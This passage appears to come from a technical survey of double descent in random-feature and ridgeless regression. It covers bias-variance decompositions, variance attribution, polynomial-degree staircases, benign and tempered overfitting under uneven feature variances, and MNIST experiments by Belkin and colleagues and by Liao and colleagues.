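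The last two values differ by 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174, which measures how much the best available function varies from one map to the next. Rocks and Mehta count this as bias, and d'Ascoli and colleagues count it as variance.

Repeating the three calculations at other widths, still with d = 4n and no noise, reproduces the three published claims. The middle column uses Rocks and Mehta's formula, $(1-n/d)^2/(1-n^2/(pd))$, when p > n.

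| p/n | Bias, averaging over noise (= total error) | Bias, averaging over noise and inputs | Bias, averaging over noise, inputs and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.766 |
| 0.9 | 7.75 | 0.775 | 0.601 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.643 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.577 | 0.563 |
| no limit | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.563 |

The last column stops changing beyond p = n because the average fit then recovers a share n/d of each coefficient, however many features there are. The middle column keeps falling because a single map also distorts the minimum-norm solution, and adding features reduces that distortion. Neither column reaches zero, even when p exceeds d and the model can express the truth exactly, because three quarters of the input directions are missing from the training data.

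Nonlinear features behave in the same way, with the recovered share u from the limit theorems in place of p/d.

### Which average to take

Rocks and Mehta defend their choice as the textbook definition, in which bias and variance describe what happens when the same model is trained on new data. The map is part of the model, so it stays fixed. They argue that averaging over maps gives the bias of an ensemble instead of the single model in use, and leads to the odd conclusion that a model gains no expressive power beyond p = n. They also object to holding the training inputs fixed while the test inputs vary, because this creates a mismatch between the two.

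d'Ascoli and colleagues have neural networks in mind, where the map stands for the random initial weights. They accept that counting its effect as bias is legitimate for a given set of features. But someone who trains a network again usually starts from new weights, so they treat the initial weights as another source of variance. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also average over everything. They want bias to measure a model's mistaken assumptions, which should not get worse as the model gains capacity. They do credit Mei and Montanari's definition with one attractive property, that the variance is zero when the labels contain no noise.

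The choice of what to average over should depend on what would be redrawn in practice. The textbook definition suits a fixed feature map applied to new data, and the full average suits retraining from scratch. Averaging over the noise alone seems less useful unless the inputs are fixed, as in a designed experiment.

### Overfitting exact labels

In the worked case, Rocks and Mehta's variance is 6.975 although every label is correct. A small example shows how this happens. Let the truth be $y = x_1 + x_2$, and take two samples, (1, 1) and (1.1, −1), with exact labels 2 and 0.1. The label falls by 1.9 while $x_1$ rises by 0.1, so a model with a constant and $x_1$ fits both samples with a slope of −19 and a constant of 21. At the new point (2, 0), where the truth is 2, it predicts −17. A model with $x_1$ and $x_2$ also has two weights for two samples, but it recovers the true weights, 1 and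 1.

The first model does not have $x_2$ as an input, so the variation that $x_2$ causes affects the fit as label noise does. Redrawing the samples would give a different extreme slope, so the error counts as variance.

Rocks and Mehta ran the same comparison in simulated linear regression with as many input features as samples. They plotted the labels against the direction in which the training inputs vary least. When the true relationship was linear and the labels had no noise, the fitted line followed it. When the true relationship was instead a tanh function of a weighted sum, which a linear model cannot reproduce, the fitted slope was badly wrong even without noise. In their formulas, every source of bias comes with a matching source of variance.

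### Dividing up the variance

d'Ascoli and colleagues also split the variance by its source. They first take the variance due to the label noise, then what remains due to the map, and lastly what remains due to the training inputs. In the worked case, this gives 0 for the noise, 6.997 for the map and 0.153 for the inputs. They conclude that the peak comes entirely from the noise and the initialisation.

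Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, point out that this conclusion depends on the order in which the variance is attributed to its sources. Taking the inputs before the map attributes 6.975 to the inputs and 0.174 to the map. They plot both orders for linear features with p = 0.8d, a small ridge penalty and noise whose standard deviation is 0.3 times the signal's. With fewer than two input dimensions per sample, initialisation dominates the variance in one plot and sampling in the other.

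The two orders differ in how they treat a single large term that involves both the map and the inputs. Lin and Dobriban, and independently Adlam and Pennington, isolate this term with the analysis of variance. The effect of the map alone is the variance, across maps, of the prediction averaged over everything else. The effect of the inputs alone is defined in the same way. The large term is the interaction, which is the variance due to both together minus the two separate effects. Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only split that treats all sources of randomness alike and in which the terms for any group of sources add up to the variance that the group explains.

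The effect of the map alone is the 0.174 found above. For the inputs alone, fix the training set and average the predictions over infinitely many maps. In the limit, the result equals ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty that Lin and Dobriban's formulas give as (d/p − 1)(1 − p/n) = 0.344. This fit recovers a share u = 0.225 of each coefficient on average, so the earlier formula for an infinitely wide model applies to it:

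$$\frac{(1-u)^2}{1-u^2d/n}=\frac{0.601}{0.7975}=0.753 .$$

Subtracting the bias of 0.601 leaves 0.153, and the interaction is whatever remains of the total.

| Part of the error | Size |
|---|---|
| Bias | 0.601 |
| Map alone | 0.174 |
| Inputs alone | 0.153 |
| Map and inputs together | 6.822 |
| Total | 7.75 |

Label noise adds two terms, an interaction with the inputs and a three-way interaction with the inputs and the map. Noise has no term of its own. For linear features, reversing the sign of every training input reverses the noise's contribution to a prediction, so that contribution cancels when we average over the inputs. With a noise variance of 0.1, the two terms are 0.025 and 0.875, and the total, including the noise in the new label, rises to 8.75.

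Adlam and Pennington prove that, for nonlinear features, only two terms diverge at p = n: the interaction between map and inputs, and the three-way interaction. Lin and Dobriban's formulas cover only linear features with p ≤ d, but they allow non-Gaussian inputs and are simple enough to evaluate by hand. Their maps have orthonormal rows instead of Gaussian entries. This difference doesn't matter in the worked case, because below the threshold the predictions depend only on which subspace the map selects.

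### Predicting the gain from averaging models

The split can be used to predict the error of an averaged model. Suppose we draw several maps and several independent training sets, fit one model for each combination and average the predictions. Adlam and Pennington show that averaging divides the map term by the number of maps, the terms without the map by the number of training sets, and the interactions involving the map by the product of the two. The bias stays the same. Their simulations with tanh features, 8,192 inputs and 16,384 samples agree with these results.

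In the worked case, averaging over ten maps with one training set reduces the error from 7.75 to 1.45, and averaging over ten training sets with one map reduces it to 1.47. The error is 0.753 with unlimited maps and 0.775 with unlimited training sets, and the latter is Rocks and Mehta's bias. So each definition of bias is the error of a particular averaged model.

Ten new maps need only computing time, but ten training sets need ten times the data, and a single fit to all that data would have an error of 0.85. Adlam and Pennington compare the two remedies by the number of models fitted. On that basis, they find that new maps usually help more in narrow models and new data in wide ones, where the effect of the map alone is small.

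d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared averaging two ReLU models with using one model of twice the width. They found that doubling the width moves the threshold, so averaging gives a lower error in some cases and a higher error in others. The same happens in the linear case. At p = n/2, averaging two models reduces the error from 1.75 to 1.28, whereas doubling the features puts the model exactly on the peak. At p = 0.9n, averaging two models gives an error of 4.25, and doubling the features gives 1.69.

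### What caused the peak

Results about the total error hold under every definition of bias and variance. These include the rate at which the error diverges at p = n and the fact that it can diverge there without label noise.

Whether the divergence at the peak counts as bias or variance depends on the definition, though less than the disagreement suggests. The bias diverges only if both the inputs and the feature map are held fixed. Averaging over either one makes it finite, so Rocks and Mehta, d'Ascoli and colleagues, and Adlam and Pennington all find a finite bias at the peak, although they disagree about its value.

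The peak can't be attributed to initialisation alone, because decomposing the variance in a different order attributes it to the training inputs. The claim that the two cause it jointly is better supported, because it correctly predicts that averaging over either one in an experiment removes the divergence. This explanation applies only to the peak at p = n in models with a random map. The peak at n = d for linear features comes from the interaction between noise and inputs.

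The explanation from small singular values survives any change of definition, because it describes a single fit and needs no averaging.

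## Other growth rates and uneven data

The phase diagrams so far assume that n, d and p grow in proportion, and most of the calculations also assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction. Real datasets often satisfy neither assumption. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so n is about $d^{1.65}$, and a few directions account for most of the variation. The divergence at p = n remains when either assumption is dropped, but new peaks can appear, and a very wide model that interpolates noisy labels can come close to the lowest possible error.

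### Learning one degree at a time

The number $d_\ell$ of independent polynomials of degree exactly ℓ in d variables is about $d^\ell/\ell!$, and $d_1=d$. For $d=100$, there are 100 linear terms, about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 167,000 cubic ones. In the proportional limit, n and p are far below $d_2$, which is why the model learns only the linear part of its target.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, instead let the numbers of features and samples grow as powers of d, with inputs drawn at random from a sphere. With unlimited data and a number of features well inside the range from $d^\ell$ to $d^{\ell+1}$, the model's error matches that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. The same holds with unlimited features and a number of samples well inside that range. In this second case, they also prove that no other rotation-invariant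 kernel method can do better.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, made both numbers finite and found that the smaller one decides the degree. Suppose the linear part of a target has variance 5, the quadratic part 3, the cubic part 1 and the label noise 1. For d = 100 the theory gives roughly these errors, including the noise in the new labels:

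| Smaller of n and p | Degrees learned | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| far below 100 | none | 10 |
| between 100 and 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| between 5,000 and 167,000 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| far above 167,000 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the error falls in steps. With 1,000 features, it stays near 5 regardless of the number of samples. The steps are rounded at d = 100 and sharpen as d grows.

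The staircase follows from the same kernel argument that explained self-induced regularisation. For a very wide model the kernel is a sum over degrees,

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{\ell}\mu_\ell^2\Big(\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}\Big)^{\ell},$$

where $\mu_\ell^2$ is the variance of the activation's degree-ℓ part. The overlap x·x′/d is 1 for an input with itself and about 0.1 for two different inputs when d = 100. Its cube is then 1 against 0.001, so the cubic term of the kernel matrix is almost a multiple of the identity. A multiple of the identity acts as a ridge penalty and teaches the model nothing. The tiny overlaps matter only when there are enough samples for them to add up, which happens around $n=d_3$. Far beyond that point, the samples determine every cubic coefficient.

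Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations with a quadratic target at d = 20, 30, 50 and 100, and the random-feature model never beat a constant prediction. They used ReLU features with a shifted threshold, max(u − 0.5, 0), because the ordinary ReLU equals u/2 + |u|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so its features can never fit the cubic part of a target.

The theorem of Mei and colleagues allows a penalty of zero, so it covers the minimum-norm interpolator directly. It holds for each fixed target function, on the sphere, on the hypercube and for other data that meet its conditions. One condition is a clear gap in the kernel's eigenvalues at the relevant size, which excludes values of n or p close to some $d_\ell$. The theorem also requires p and n to differ by a polynomial factor, which excludes p = n.

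*Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) replaces random inputs with any fixed inputs of unit length whose overlaps are small enough that a high power of them is negligible. It shows that a model with p much larger than n behaves like its kernel limit, then proves a lower bound on the test error, since the model can't learn polynomials above a certain degree. This result is more general but less precise. For n proportional to d on a sphere, its condition rules out learning beyond degree 2, while the exact limit rules out learning beyond degree 1. A lower bound like this can show that a model fails on some targets, but it can't give the error on the rest.

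### Peaks on the staircase

The error can rise at the edges of the steps and on the line p = n. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, calculated the limiting error there. Let ℓ be the degree that the model is learning. The model has already learned every lower degree, so those parts contribute no error. Let r² now stand for the variance of the target's degree-ℓ part, and σ² for the label noise plus the variance of all higher-degree parts.

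The equations turn out to be the ones from the proportional limit, with $d_\ell$ in place of d. The linear-to-nonlinear ratio ζ² becomes the variance of the activation's degree-ℓ part divided by that of its higher-degree parts. For ReLU at the quadratic step this ratio is 1/(π − 3), or about 7.06, compared with 2.75 at the linear step. In the ridgeless limit, with u again the share of each coefficient that the model recovers, the three regimes are:

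| Sizes | Test error | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| p much smaller than n | $r^2(1-u)+\sigma^2$, where u depends on $p/d_\ell$ | none |
| p proportional to n | the formulas for the proportional limit, with $d_\ell$ for d | diverges at p = n |
| p much larger than n | $\dfrac{r^2(1-u)^2+\sigma^2}{1-u^2d_\ell/n}$, where u depends on $n/d_\ell$ | finite, near $n=d_\ell$ |

When features are scarce, the error comes only from what those features cannot express, as it would with unlimited data. When samples are scarce, the error is that of the kernel method, and adding features does not change it. Hu and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the error is roughly the larger of the error with infinite n and the error with infinite p.

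If n and p are comparable and both lie strictly between two steps, u tends to zero and the error simplifies to (r² + σ²)/(1 − p/n) for p < n and (r² + σ²)/(1 − n/p) for p > n. The double-descent peak therefore occurs on a flat stretch of the staircase. On the stretch at height 5 in the example above, the error is 10 at both p = n/2 and p = 2n, and 5.6 at p = 10n. In this range the error falls a second time as p grows past n, but it never drops below its level with very few features.

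The finite peaks near $n=d_\ell$ have the same cause as the linear peak at n = d, with the degree-ℓ coefficients in place of the linear ones. Here are the limiting errors for infinitely many ReLU features at the quadratic step, where $d_2$ is about d²/2:

| n/d₂ | Quadratic part 10, noise 1 | Quadratic part 1, noise 5 |
|---|---|---|
| far below 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
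| 1 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| far above 1 | 1 | 5 |

The error only falls when the signal is strong, but it rises to 9.7 and then falls when the signal is weak. The "noise" here includes any cubic and higher-degree parts of the target, so the error can peak even when every label is exact.

At the peak, extra features increase the error. With d = 100 and 5,000 samples of the weak-signal problem, the infinitely wide model has an error of 9.7. A model whose number of features is well above 100 and well below 5,000 has an error of about 6, because it can't represent quadratic functions and so doesn't fit the noise. Hu and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Their formula gives a tall peak when the penalty and 1/ζ are both small, because the two act together as a regulariser. This contradicts their discussion, where they say that these peaks need both to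 be large.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues complements that of Mei and colleagues. It covers the edges and the line p = n, but it requires random coefficients for the target's high-degree parts and a fixed positive penalty, which they shrink only after the sizes have grown. In simulations with d = 50, averaged over 100 runs, the double-descent peak appeared at p = n for sizes of order d² and $d^{1.5}$.

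An extra peak can also appear when the network's first layer is trainable. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020), Adlam and Pennington calculated the error of a two-layer network whose layers both train in the lazy regime. With N hidden units, such a network has about Nd weights. If n, d and N grow in proportion, the number of weights is of order n², far past the interpolation threshold, but the test error can still have another peak there. The gradients for the output weights are N ordinary random features, and their matrix is nearly singular when N is close to n. The gradients for the first-layer weights add a positive amount to every eigenvalue, so this peak stays finite. The curve can therefore have one peak when the number of weights is near n and another when it is of order n².

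### Many noisy copies of a few inputs

The staircase is a case of uneven variance, since the kernel has a few directions of large variance for linear functions, many more of smaller variance for quadratic ones, and so on. Uneven variance can also come from the data. Hastie and colleagues study a simple example, the latent-space model.

In this model the label is a linear function of d hidden numbers z. The analyst observes p > d features instead of z, each a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus independent noise of variance 1. Each feature's weight vector has length 1, so signal and noise have equal variance in every feature. The model is nearly the same as the Gaussian approximation to nonlinear random features, in which independent noise replaces the nonlinear part of the activation.

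Each added column is another noisy measurement of the same d hidden numbers, whereas in plain regression on independent inputs it brings its own true coefficient to estimate. Averaging over many measurements cancels their noise, so the fit approaches regression on the hidden numbers themselves. The covariance has d directions with variance 1 + p/d and p − d directions with variance 1, and the signal lies entirely in the high-variance directions.

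Hastie and colleagues derive an exact limit for the error. The table uses n = 20d, a signal of variance 1 and no label noise. Its errors include the part of the label that the features can't express, which Hastie and colleagues leave out.

| p/n | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | diverges |
| 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.005 |
| no limit | 0.0026 |

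Beyond the threshold the error falls steadily, and by p = 1.5n it is already lower than that of any model with p < n. The infinitely wide model has the lowest error, whereas in plain regression with equal variances the second minimum was only local.

The best penalty also differs. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, Hastie and colleagues find that a penalty shrinking to zero gives the lowest error for large p, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty. This agrees with the critical signal-to-noise ratio for random features, since the signal-to-noise ratio here is 100 and ζ² is 1. The steady fall depends on the alignment between signal and covariance. If the true coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, the curve resembles the one for equal variances.

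### When interpolating noise is harmless

A single formula covers all these cases. Let $s_k$ be the variance of the features along direction k, and let $\beta_k^2$ be the variance of the target along it. Defilippis and colleagues give the error of the infinitely wide model, which without a penalty is

$$n=\sum_k\frac{s_k}{s_k+\nu},\qquad
\text{test error}=\frac{\sum_k\beta_k^2\big(\frac{\nu}{s_k+\nu}\big)^2+\sigma^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_k\big(\frac{s_k}{s_k+\nu}\big)^2}.$$

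The first equation determines ν, which acts as a ridge penalty. The fit recovers a share $s_k/(s_k+\nu)$ of the coefficient along direction $k$, and these shares add up to the number of samples, $n$. Plain minimum-norm regression on inputs with variances $s_k$ follows the same formula. The noise multiplier is one over the denominator, so noise does little harm if the squared shares add up to much less than $n$.

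Suppose k directions have variances far above ν and the others have variances far below it. The strong directions contribute about k to the sum of squared shares. Each weak direction has a share of about $s_i/\nu$, and together the weak shares must use up nearly all n samples, which makes ν about $\frac1n\sum_{i>k}s_i$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\nu}\Big)^2\approx\frac kn+\frac{n}{R_k},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}.$$

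$R_k$ is an effective rank. It equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance, and it is smaller if a few of them dominate.

In 2020 Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler turned this into a theorem for linear regression, in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*. They use a further effective rank, $r_k=\sum_{i>k}s_i/s_{k+1}$, and take k to be the smallest number for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times n. Interpolating noisy labels is harmless in the limit if three things hold:

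- k/n tends to zero, so that few directions are strong;
- $n/R_k$ tends to zero, so that the weak directions far outnumber the samples;
- $r_0/n$ tends to zero, so that the total variance is small compared with n times the largest variance, and the fit does not shrink the signal much.

For example, take n = 1,000, with 10 directions of variance 1 that carry the signal and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. The strong directions raise the noise level by a fraction 10/1,000 and the weak ones by 1,000/100,000, a total of 2 per cent, even though the fit reproduces every noisy label. The built-in penalty ν is 0.01 and shrinks the true coefficients by 1 per cent. The weak directions absorb the label noise and hardly affect new predictions, as do the narrow spikes that a nonlinear activation supplies.

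Their theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the error due to noise at finite sizes. Both are constant multiples of $\sigma^2(k/n+n/R_k)$ when this quantity is small, so they can settle whether the harm disappears. The constants are not sharp, however, so the theorem can't give the height of a peak or predict that the error is 2 per cent above the noise, as the exact formula can.

The conditions are hard to meet when the list of variances stays fixed as n grows. Power-law variances, $s_k=k^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1, do not meet them. Variances that fall like $1/(k\log^2k)$ do, but only because their sum barely converges.

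### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

The test error can stay bounded even when the conditions fail. In 2022 Mallinar, Simon and colleagues proposed three classes of overfitting for interpolating methods, based on how the test error behaves as the sample size grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error tends to the noise level σ², tempered if it tends to a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if it grows without bound.

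Power-law variances give the tempered class, and the formula above gives the limit exactly. For large n, both sums in it become integrals. The sum of squared shares is 1 − 1/α times the sum of the shares, which is n. The noise multiplier is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-1/\alpha)}=\alpha,$$

so the error tends to ασ², which is the result Mallinar and colleagues report. With α = 2 an interpolating kernel method ends up at twice the noise level, and more data never improves on that. With α = 1.2 it ends up only 20 per cent above the noise. Variances that fall faster than any power make the error catastrophic, since too few weak directions remain to absorb the noise.

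Mallinar and colleagues obtained the classes from a closed-form estimate of the kernel method's error. Defilippis and colleagues prove such a formula, but only for a positive penalty and under conditions on how the features concentrate. The three limits for interpolation without a penalty are therefore better supported by calculation than by proof.

### Placing the peaks

The formula for uneven variances can also be used to design a spectrum that produces several peaks in the error. One example is minimum-norm regression on three groups of inputs: 100 with variance 1, 1,000 with variance $10^{-4}$, and 10,000 with variance $10^{-8}$. The labels are pure noise of variance 1, so the error equals the noise multiplier.

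| n | Test error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 400 | 1.9 |
| 1,100 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 1.9 |
| 11,100 | diverges |
| 50,000 | 1.3 |

The peaks are at 100, 1,100 and 11,100, the running totals of the group sizes. When n reaches one of these totals, there are just enough samples to determine the coefficients of another group. The fainter groups behave like a small ridge penalty, which keeps the first two peaks finite. Bringing the variances of two neighbouring groups closer together strengthens this penalty and lowers the peak between them. The staircase has the same structure, with the activation producing the groups of $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ directions.

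These peaks appear as n grows. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) instead produce peaks by keeping n fixed and adding features one at a time to a linear regression. From n + 8 features onward, they can make each new feature raise or lower the expected error, in any order they choose, by choosing its distribution. A Gaussian feature with a small enough variance lowers the error, provided the signal is absent or weak compared with the noise. To raise the error, they use a mixture of three narrow Gaussians centred at −μ, 0 and μ.

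The mixture can raise the expected error by any amount because of a rare event. With probability $3^{-n}$, every training sample takes a value from the narrow group around zero. The fit then assigns a weight to a feature that has hardly varied, and this weight produces an enormous error on a new sample with the value μ. With 20 samples, this happens in about one dataset in 3.5 billion. The expected error includes such datasets, but an experimenter would almost certainly never see one. The resulting huge peaks are therefore real features of the expected error but poor predictions for any one dataset, unlike the peaks in the table above, which come from the typical size of the smallest eigenvalues. The problem also changes as features are added, because the label depends on all the features revealed so far. Bach's objection to plain regression applies here too.

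Chen and colleagues explain why they calculated the loss instead of bounding it. Liang and co-authors had earlier proved an upper bound on the error of minimum-norm kernel regression, and that bound rises and falls several times. An upper bound with peaks doesn't show that the error has any, because the true curve could pass smoothly underneath. The bound's valleys are more informative, since the error must be low wherever the bound is low. Proving that a peak exists requires an exact value or a lower bound at the peak, and an upper bound on each side.

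### Error rates without a growing dimension

On many real problems d is fixed, so a growth rate in d means little. The approximation of Defilippis and colleagues needs no limit in d, so it can be used to predict how fast the error falls as n grows. The proportional limit cannot be used for this because the error tends to a constant in that limit.

They assume power laws. The feature variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, and the target's variance along direction k falls as $k^{-(1+2\alpha\rho)}$, where a larger ρ means a smoother target. The penalty λ, here in the form with a factor of 1/n on the squared errors, and the number of features p are also powers of n. For noisy labels, the error above the noise level then falls at best as

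$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha\rho}{2\alpha\rho+1}}\qquad(\rho\le1),$$

which matches the best rate that any method can guarantee for targets of this kind.

When α = 2 and ρ = 1/2, the best rate is $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. A penalty of λ = $n^{-2/3}$ achieves this rate. With that penalty, the fit recovers the directions whose variance $k^{-2}$ exceeds λ, which are the first $n^{1/3}$. Estimating that many coefficients from n samples adds an error of about $n^{1/3}/n=n^{-2/3}$ from noise. The fit misses the signal in the remaining directions, which is the sum of $k^{-3}$ beyond $k=n^{1/3}$ and is also of order $n^{-2/3}$. A weaker penalty would increase the error from noise, and a stronger one would increase the missed signal.

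The model needs only about $n^{1/3}$ features, since that is how many directions the fit uses. For a million samples, this means hundreds of features, up to a constant factor. Rudi and Rosasco proved in 2017 that $n^{2/3}$ features suffice, or 10,000 in this example. Their result is an upper bound on the number required, so it doesn't rule out a smaller model. With fewer than $n^{1/3}$ features the exact rate is slower, so about $n^{1/3}$ is the minimum.

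This differs from the staircase, where the random-feature model needs p well above n to be sure of matching the kernel method, because the assumptions are different. Hu and colleagues point out that classical results such as Rudi and Rosasco's keep d fixed and place the target in a fixed class of smooth functions, while the staircase theorems let d grow and allow any target of finite variance. The error falls continuously in the classical setting but stays constant along each step of the staircase.

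The power laws also produce a phase diagram. Around the best penalty and beyond it, the error comes mainly from missed signal if the penalty is too strong or the features too few, and mainly from noise if the penalty is too weak. When p is at least of order n and the penalty is weak enough for the model to interpolate, the error stops falling as n grows. This plateau is the tempered class again, and for α = 2 and a very wide model it lies σ² above the noise. Without label noise there is no plateau, and for the same exponents an interpolating model's error falls as $n^{-2}$, three times the best exponent possible with noisy labels.

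Defilippis and colleagues calculate these rates for their approximating formula across the whole map. They prove that the true error follows the formula at the best penalty and in a region around it, but their proof does not cover arbitrarily weak penalties.

The staircase formulas may not carry over to classification, because Wen and colleagues found that Gaussian equivalence can fail for sizes of order d². The power-law rates extend to a chain of two models in which the second learns from the first's predictions. The 2026 work on weak-to-strong generalisation finds that the second model's error can fall at a faster rate than the first's.

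## Experiments with random features on real and synthetic data

For nonlinear features, all the calculations give a divergence at p = n, regardless of the activation, input dimension or growth rates. Real datasets violate most of the assumptions behind these calculations. For example, photographs and ocean temperatures are not Gaussian, and nobody knows their signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers have fitted random features to such data and looked for the predicted peak at p = n.

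### Ten thousand digits

The best-known of these experiments is in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), the paper that gave double descent its name. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted random Fourier features to 10,000 MNIST digits. Each random frequency $v$ gives one complex feature, $e^{iv\cdot x}$, whose real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine. The model has ten outputs, one per digit, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. All ten outputs share the same feature matrix, so their number does not change the threshold. When many weight vectors fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

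They increased the number of features, N, from far below n to well beyond it. The test error traced the classical U shape, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000. At the peak, the classifier had "no predictive ability", which means an error of about 90 per cent with ten digits. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The exact Gaussian kernel method, which the model approaches as N grows, had a lower error than the model did at any finite N.

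The position of this peak depends on whether the fit is real-valued or complex-valued. N complex features have 2N real weights, so a real-valued fit could match 10,000 labels with 5,000 frequencies. A complex-valued fit must also make the imaginary part of every prediction zero, which doubles the number of conditions and moves the threshold to N = n. Belkin and colleagues describe their functions as real-valued but place the threshold at N = 10,000, so either the fit was complex or N counts cosines and sines separately. In both cases the peak occurs where the number of real weights equals the number of conditions. They also found a threshold of 10,000 with random ReLU features, which are real-valued and so avoid this ambiguity.

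The same threshold appeared for CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers from street images (SVHN), speech recordings (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts. The input dimension in these datasets runs from 100 to 1,024, well below n, so linear random features could not have fitted the labels exactly. These experiments therefore test the prediction that nonlinear features interpolate once p reaches n, whatever the input dimension. Each curve comes from a single run, because Belkin and colleagues found that repeated runs hardly differed.

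### The norm of the weights

The weight vector was longest at the threshold and shrank steadily as N grew past it. In a small example from the same paper, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with one-dimensional inputs, using 40 random ReLU features and then 4,000. Both fits pass through every point, but the curve with 4,000 features is visibly smoother. The norm of the weights, multiplied by the square root of N, fell from about 695 to 159. They scaled the norms this way because spreading the same function over more features shortens the weight vector even if the function does not change.

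Their explanation of the second descent is that a larger model contains smoother functions that fit the data, and the minimum-norm rule finds them. They support it with a theorem for noise-free labels and inputs spread uniformly over a cube. The gap between the true function and any function that fits all the labels is at most a constant times

$$e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}$$

times the sum of the two functions' norms, where B is another constant. A smaller norm therefore gives a smaller bound. The bound improves quickly with more data when d = 1. For images with 784 pixels, however, $(n/\log n)^{1/d}$ is 1.009 at n = 10,000 and 1.014 at a million, so more data barely changes it. For the digits, the case for the small-norm explanation therefore rests on the measured curves.

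*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) contains a more direct test, with random ReLU features on 3,000 MNIST images. The test pulled the fits towards a random point at distance R from the origin instead of towards the origin. With R = 0, the usual double descent appeared. As R increased, the error beyond the threshold grew and the curve came to resemble the classical one.

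This happens because the interpolating solution nearest to a point q is the minimum-norm solution plus the part of q orthogonal to the rows of Z. If q has length R and a random direction, that part has an average squared length of R²(1 − n/p). This is zero at the threshold, half of R² at p = 2n and nine tenths of R² at p = 10n, so the damage is greatest for the widest models. The second descent therefore depends on which interpolating solution the fit selects as well as on the number of weights.

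### The same shape in networks and forests

Belkin and colleagues also trained both layers of a two-layer network on 4,000 digits. The threshold came at about 50 hidden units, where the number of weights equalled the number of samples times the number of outputs, or 40,000. Below the threshold, they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one so that the training error fell steadily with size. When they started every network from fresh random weights, the curve was noisier but still had its peak. By the same count, a network would need about a billion weights to interpolate ImageNet, which has a million images and a thousand classes. Many image networks of the time were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues placed them in the classical regime.

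For random forests, they first let a tree grow more leaves until it fit every sample, then averaged an increasing number of fully grown trees. The error curve has the same shape, but its horizontal axis measures the number of leaves before the peak and the number of trees after it. The second descent in forests comes from averaging trees, so it provides little evidence about least squares.

### Random Fourier features with a prediction to match

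Belkin and colleagues had no formula for the height or shape of their curves. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, derived one that takes the dataset as input. They start from a weakness in the kernel approximation that random features were invented for. With many frequencies, every entry of the n × n matrix of feature inner products is close to the corresponding Gaussian kernel value, but the matrix as a whole can still be far from the kernel matrix. They illustrate the problem with a covariance matrix estimated from 100 samples per variable. Each entry is accurate, yet the eigenvalues, which should all be 1, range from 0.81 to 1.21.

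Liao and colleagues hold the training data fixed and let n, d and the number of frequencies grow in proportion. Here p is twice the number of frequencies. The Gaussian kernel is the sum of a cosine part and a sine part, and in this limit the random-feature fit behaves like kernel regression with the two parts divided by 1 + δ_cos and 1 + δ_sin. The data determine these two positive numbers through a pair of equations. For p > n, letting the penalty shrink to zero in those equations gives

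$$\frac{\delta_{\cos}}{1+\delta_{\cos}}+\frac{\delta_{\sin}}{1+\delta_{\sin}}=\frac{2n}{p}.$$

Each fraction on the left is below 1, so the equation has a solution only if p > n. As p falls towards n, both numbers grow without limit. The argument requires only that the training inputs are distinct, so the threshold is p = n, or n/2 frequencies, for both digits and Gaussian data.

They tested the theory on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7, with 784 pixels and n = 1,000 samples. One experiment varied the ridge penalty for models with 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 frequencies, which gave 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 features per sample. Averaged over 30 runs, the measured training errors matched the calculated ones "almost perfectly". The uncorrected Gaussian kernel gave clearly wrong predictions, especially for the smaller models. Another experiment tracked the two correction numbers as features were added,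 at penalties of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻³, 1 and 10. At the smallest penalty, they change abruptly when the number of features p equals n, and this change fades as the penalty grows.

Liao and colleagues prove that the test error has a singular peak at the same place, and report that the calculated test errors match the measured ones on MNIST and other real datasets. The training formula holds for any data of bounded size. The test formula also requires the test images to be statistically similar to the training images, a condition that the output of image generators, for example, satisfies. Both formulas are computed from the kernel matrix of the actual images, so they predict the curve for a given dataset but do not reduce it to a few ratios.

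### Conditioning and error in the same simulation

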